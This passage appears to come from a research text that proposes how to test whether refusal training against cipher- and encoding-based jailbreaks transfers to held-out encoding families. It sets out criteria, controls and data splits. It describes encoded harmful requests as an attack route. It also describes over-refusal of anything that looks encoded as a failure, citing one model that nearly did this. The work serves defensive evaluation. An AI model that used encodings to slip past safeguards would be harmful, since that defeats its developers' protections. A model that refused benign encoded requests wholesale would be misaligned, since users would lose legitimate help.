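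New keys for a familiar cipher would not be enough to test this. Suppose developers train a model to refuse in many letter substitutions, in reversed text and in codes that use pairs of characters. A new substitution would show only whether refusal had spread within one family. Researchers would need to keep whole families out of the safety training, such as variable-length codes, invented vocabularies and small notations, and then teach these to the model in the prompt with harmless examples. General transfer would require the following results in each held-out family:

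1. The model performs harmless tasks nearly as well as in plain text, and no worse than before the safety training.
2. Its harmful-compliance rate falls close to its plain-text rate.
3. It still answers harmless requests that match the harmful ones in subject and structure, including some with alarming words.
4. It improves more than a control model that trained on the same number of refusals in plain text.

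Each family needs its own result because an average could hide a complete failure in one of them. The evaluation also needs matched harmless requests, because a model could meet the harmful-compliance target by refusing everything that looks encoded. Llama 3.1 8B nearly did this with look-alike characters.

The harmful requests used for testing should also be absent from training. Neuwinger and colleagues split their data by the original English request, so no translation or variation of a test request appears in training. Without a similar split, a model might only be recognizing a familiar request in a new encoding, which is a narrower ability than recognizing an unfamiliar harmful request in that encoding.

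Training on many encodings might mainly teach the model to decode a prompt before answering. That would be useful, but it would not extend to notations with no original sentence to recover. Researchers should therefore report separately how often the model refuses without first recovering the plain text.

Finally, researchers could vary the number of encoding families in the safety training while keeping the number of examples fixed. If compliance with harmful requests in the held-out families fell steadily as the training covered more families, variety itself would be helping. If it fell only in held-out families that closely resembled the training ones, developers would still have to add examples from each new group of similar families.
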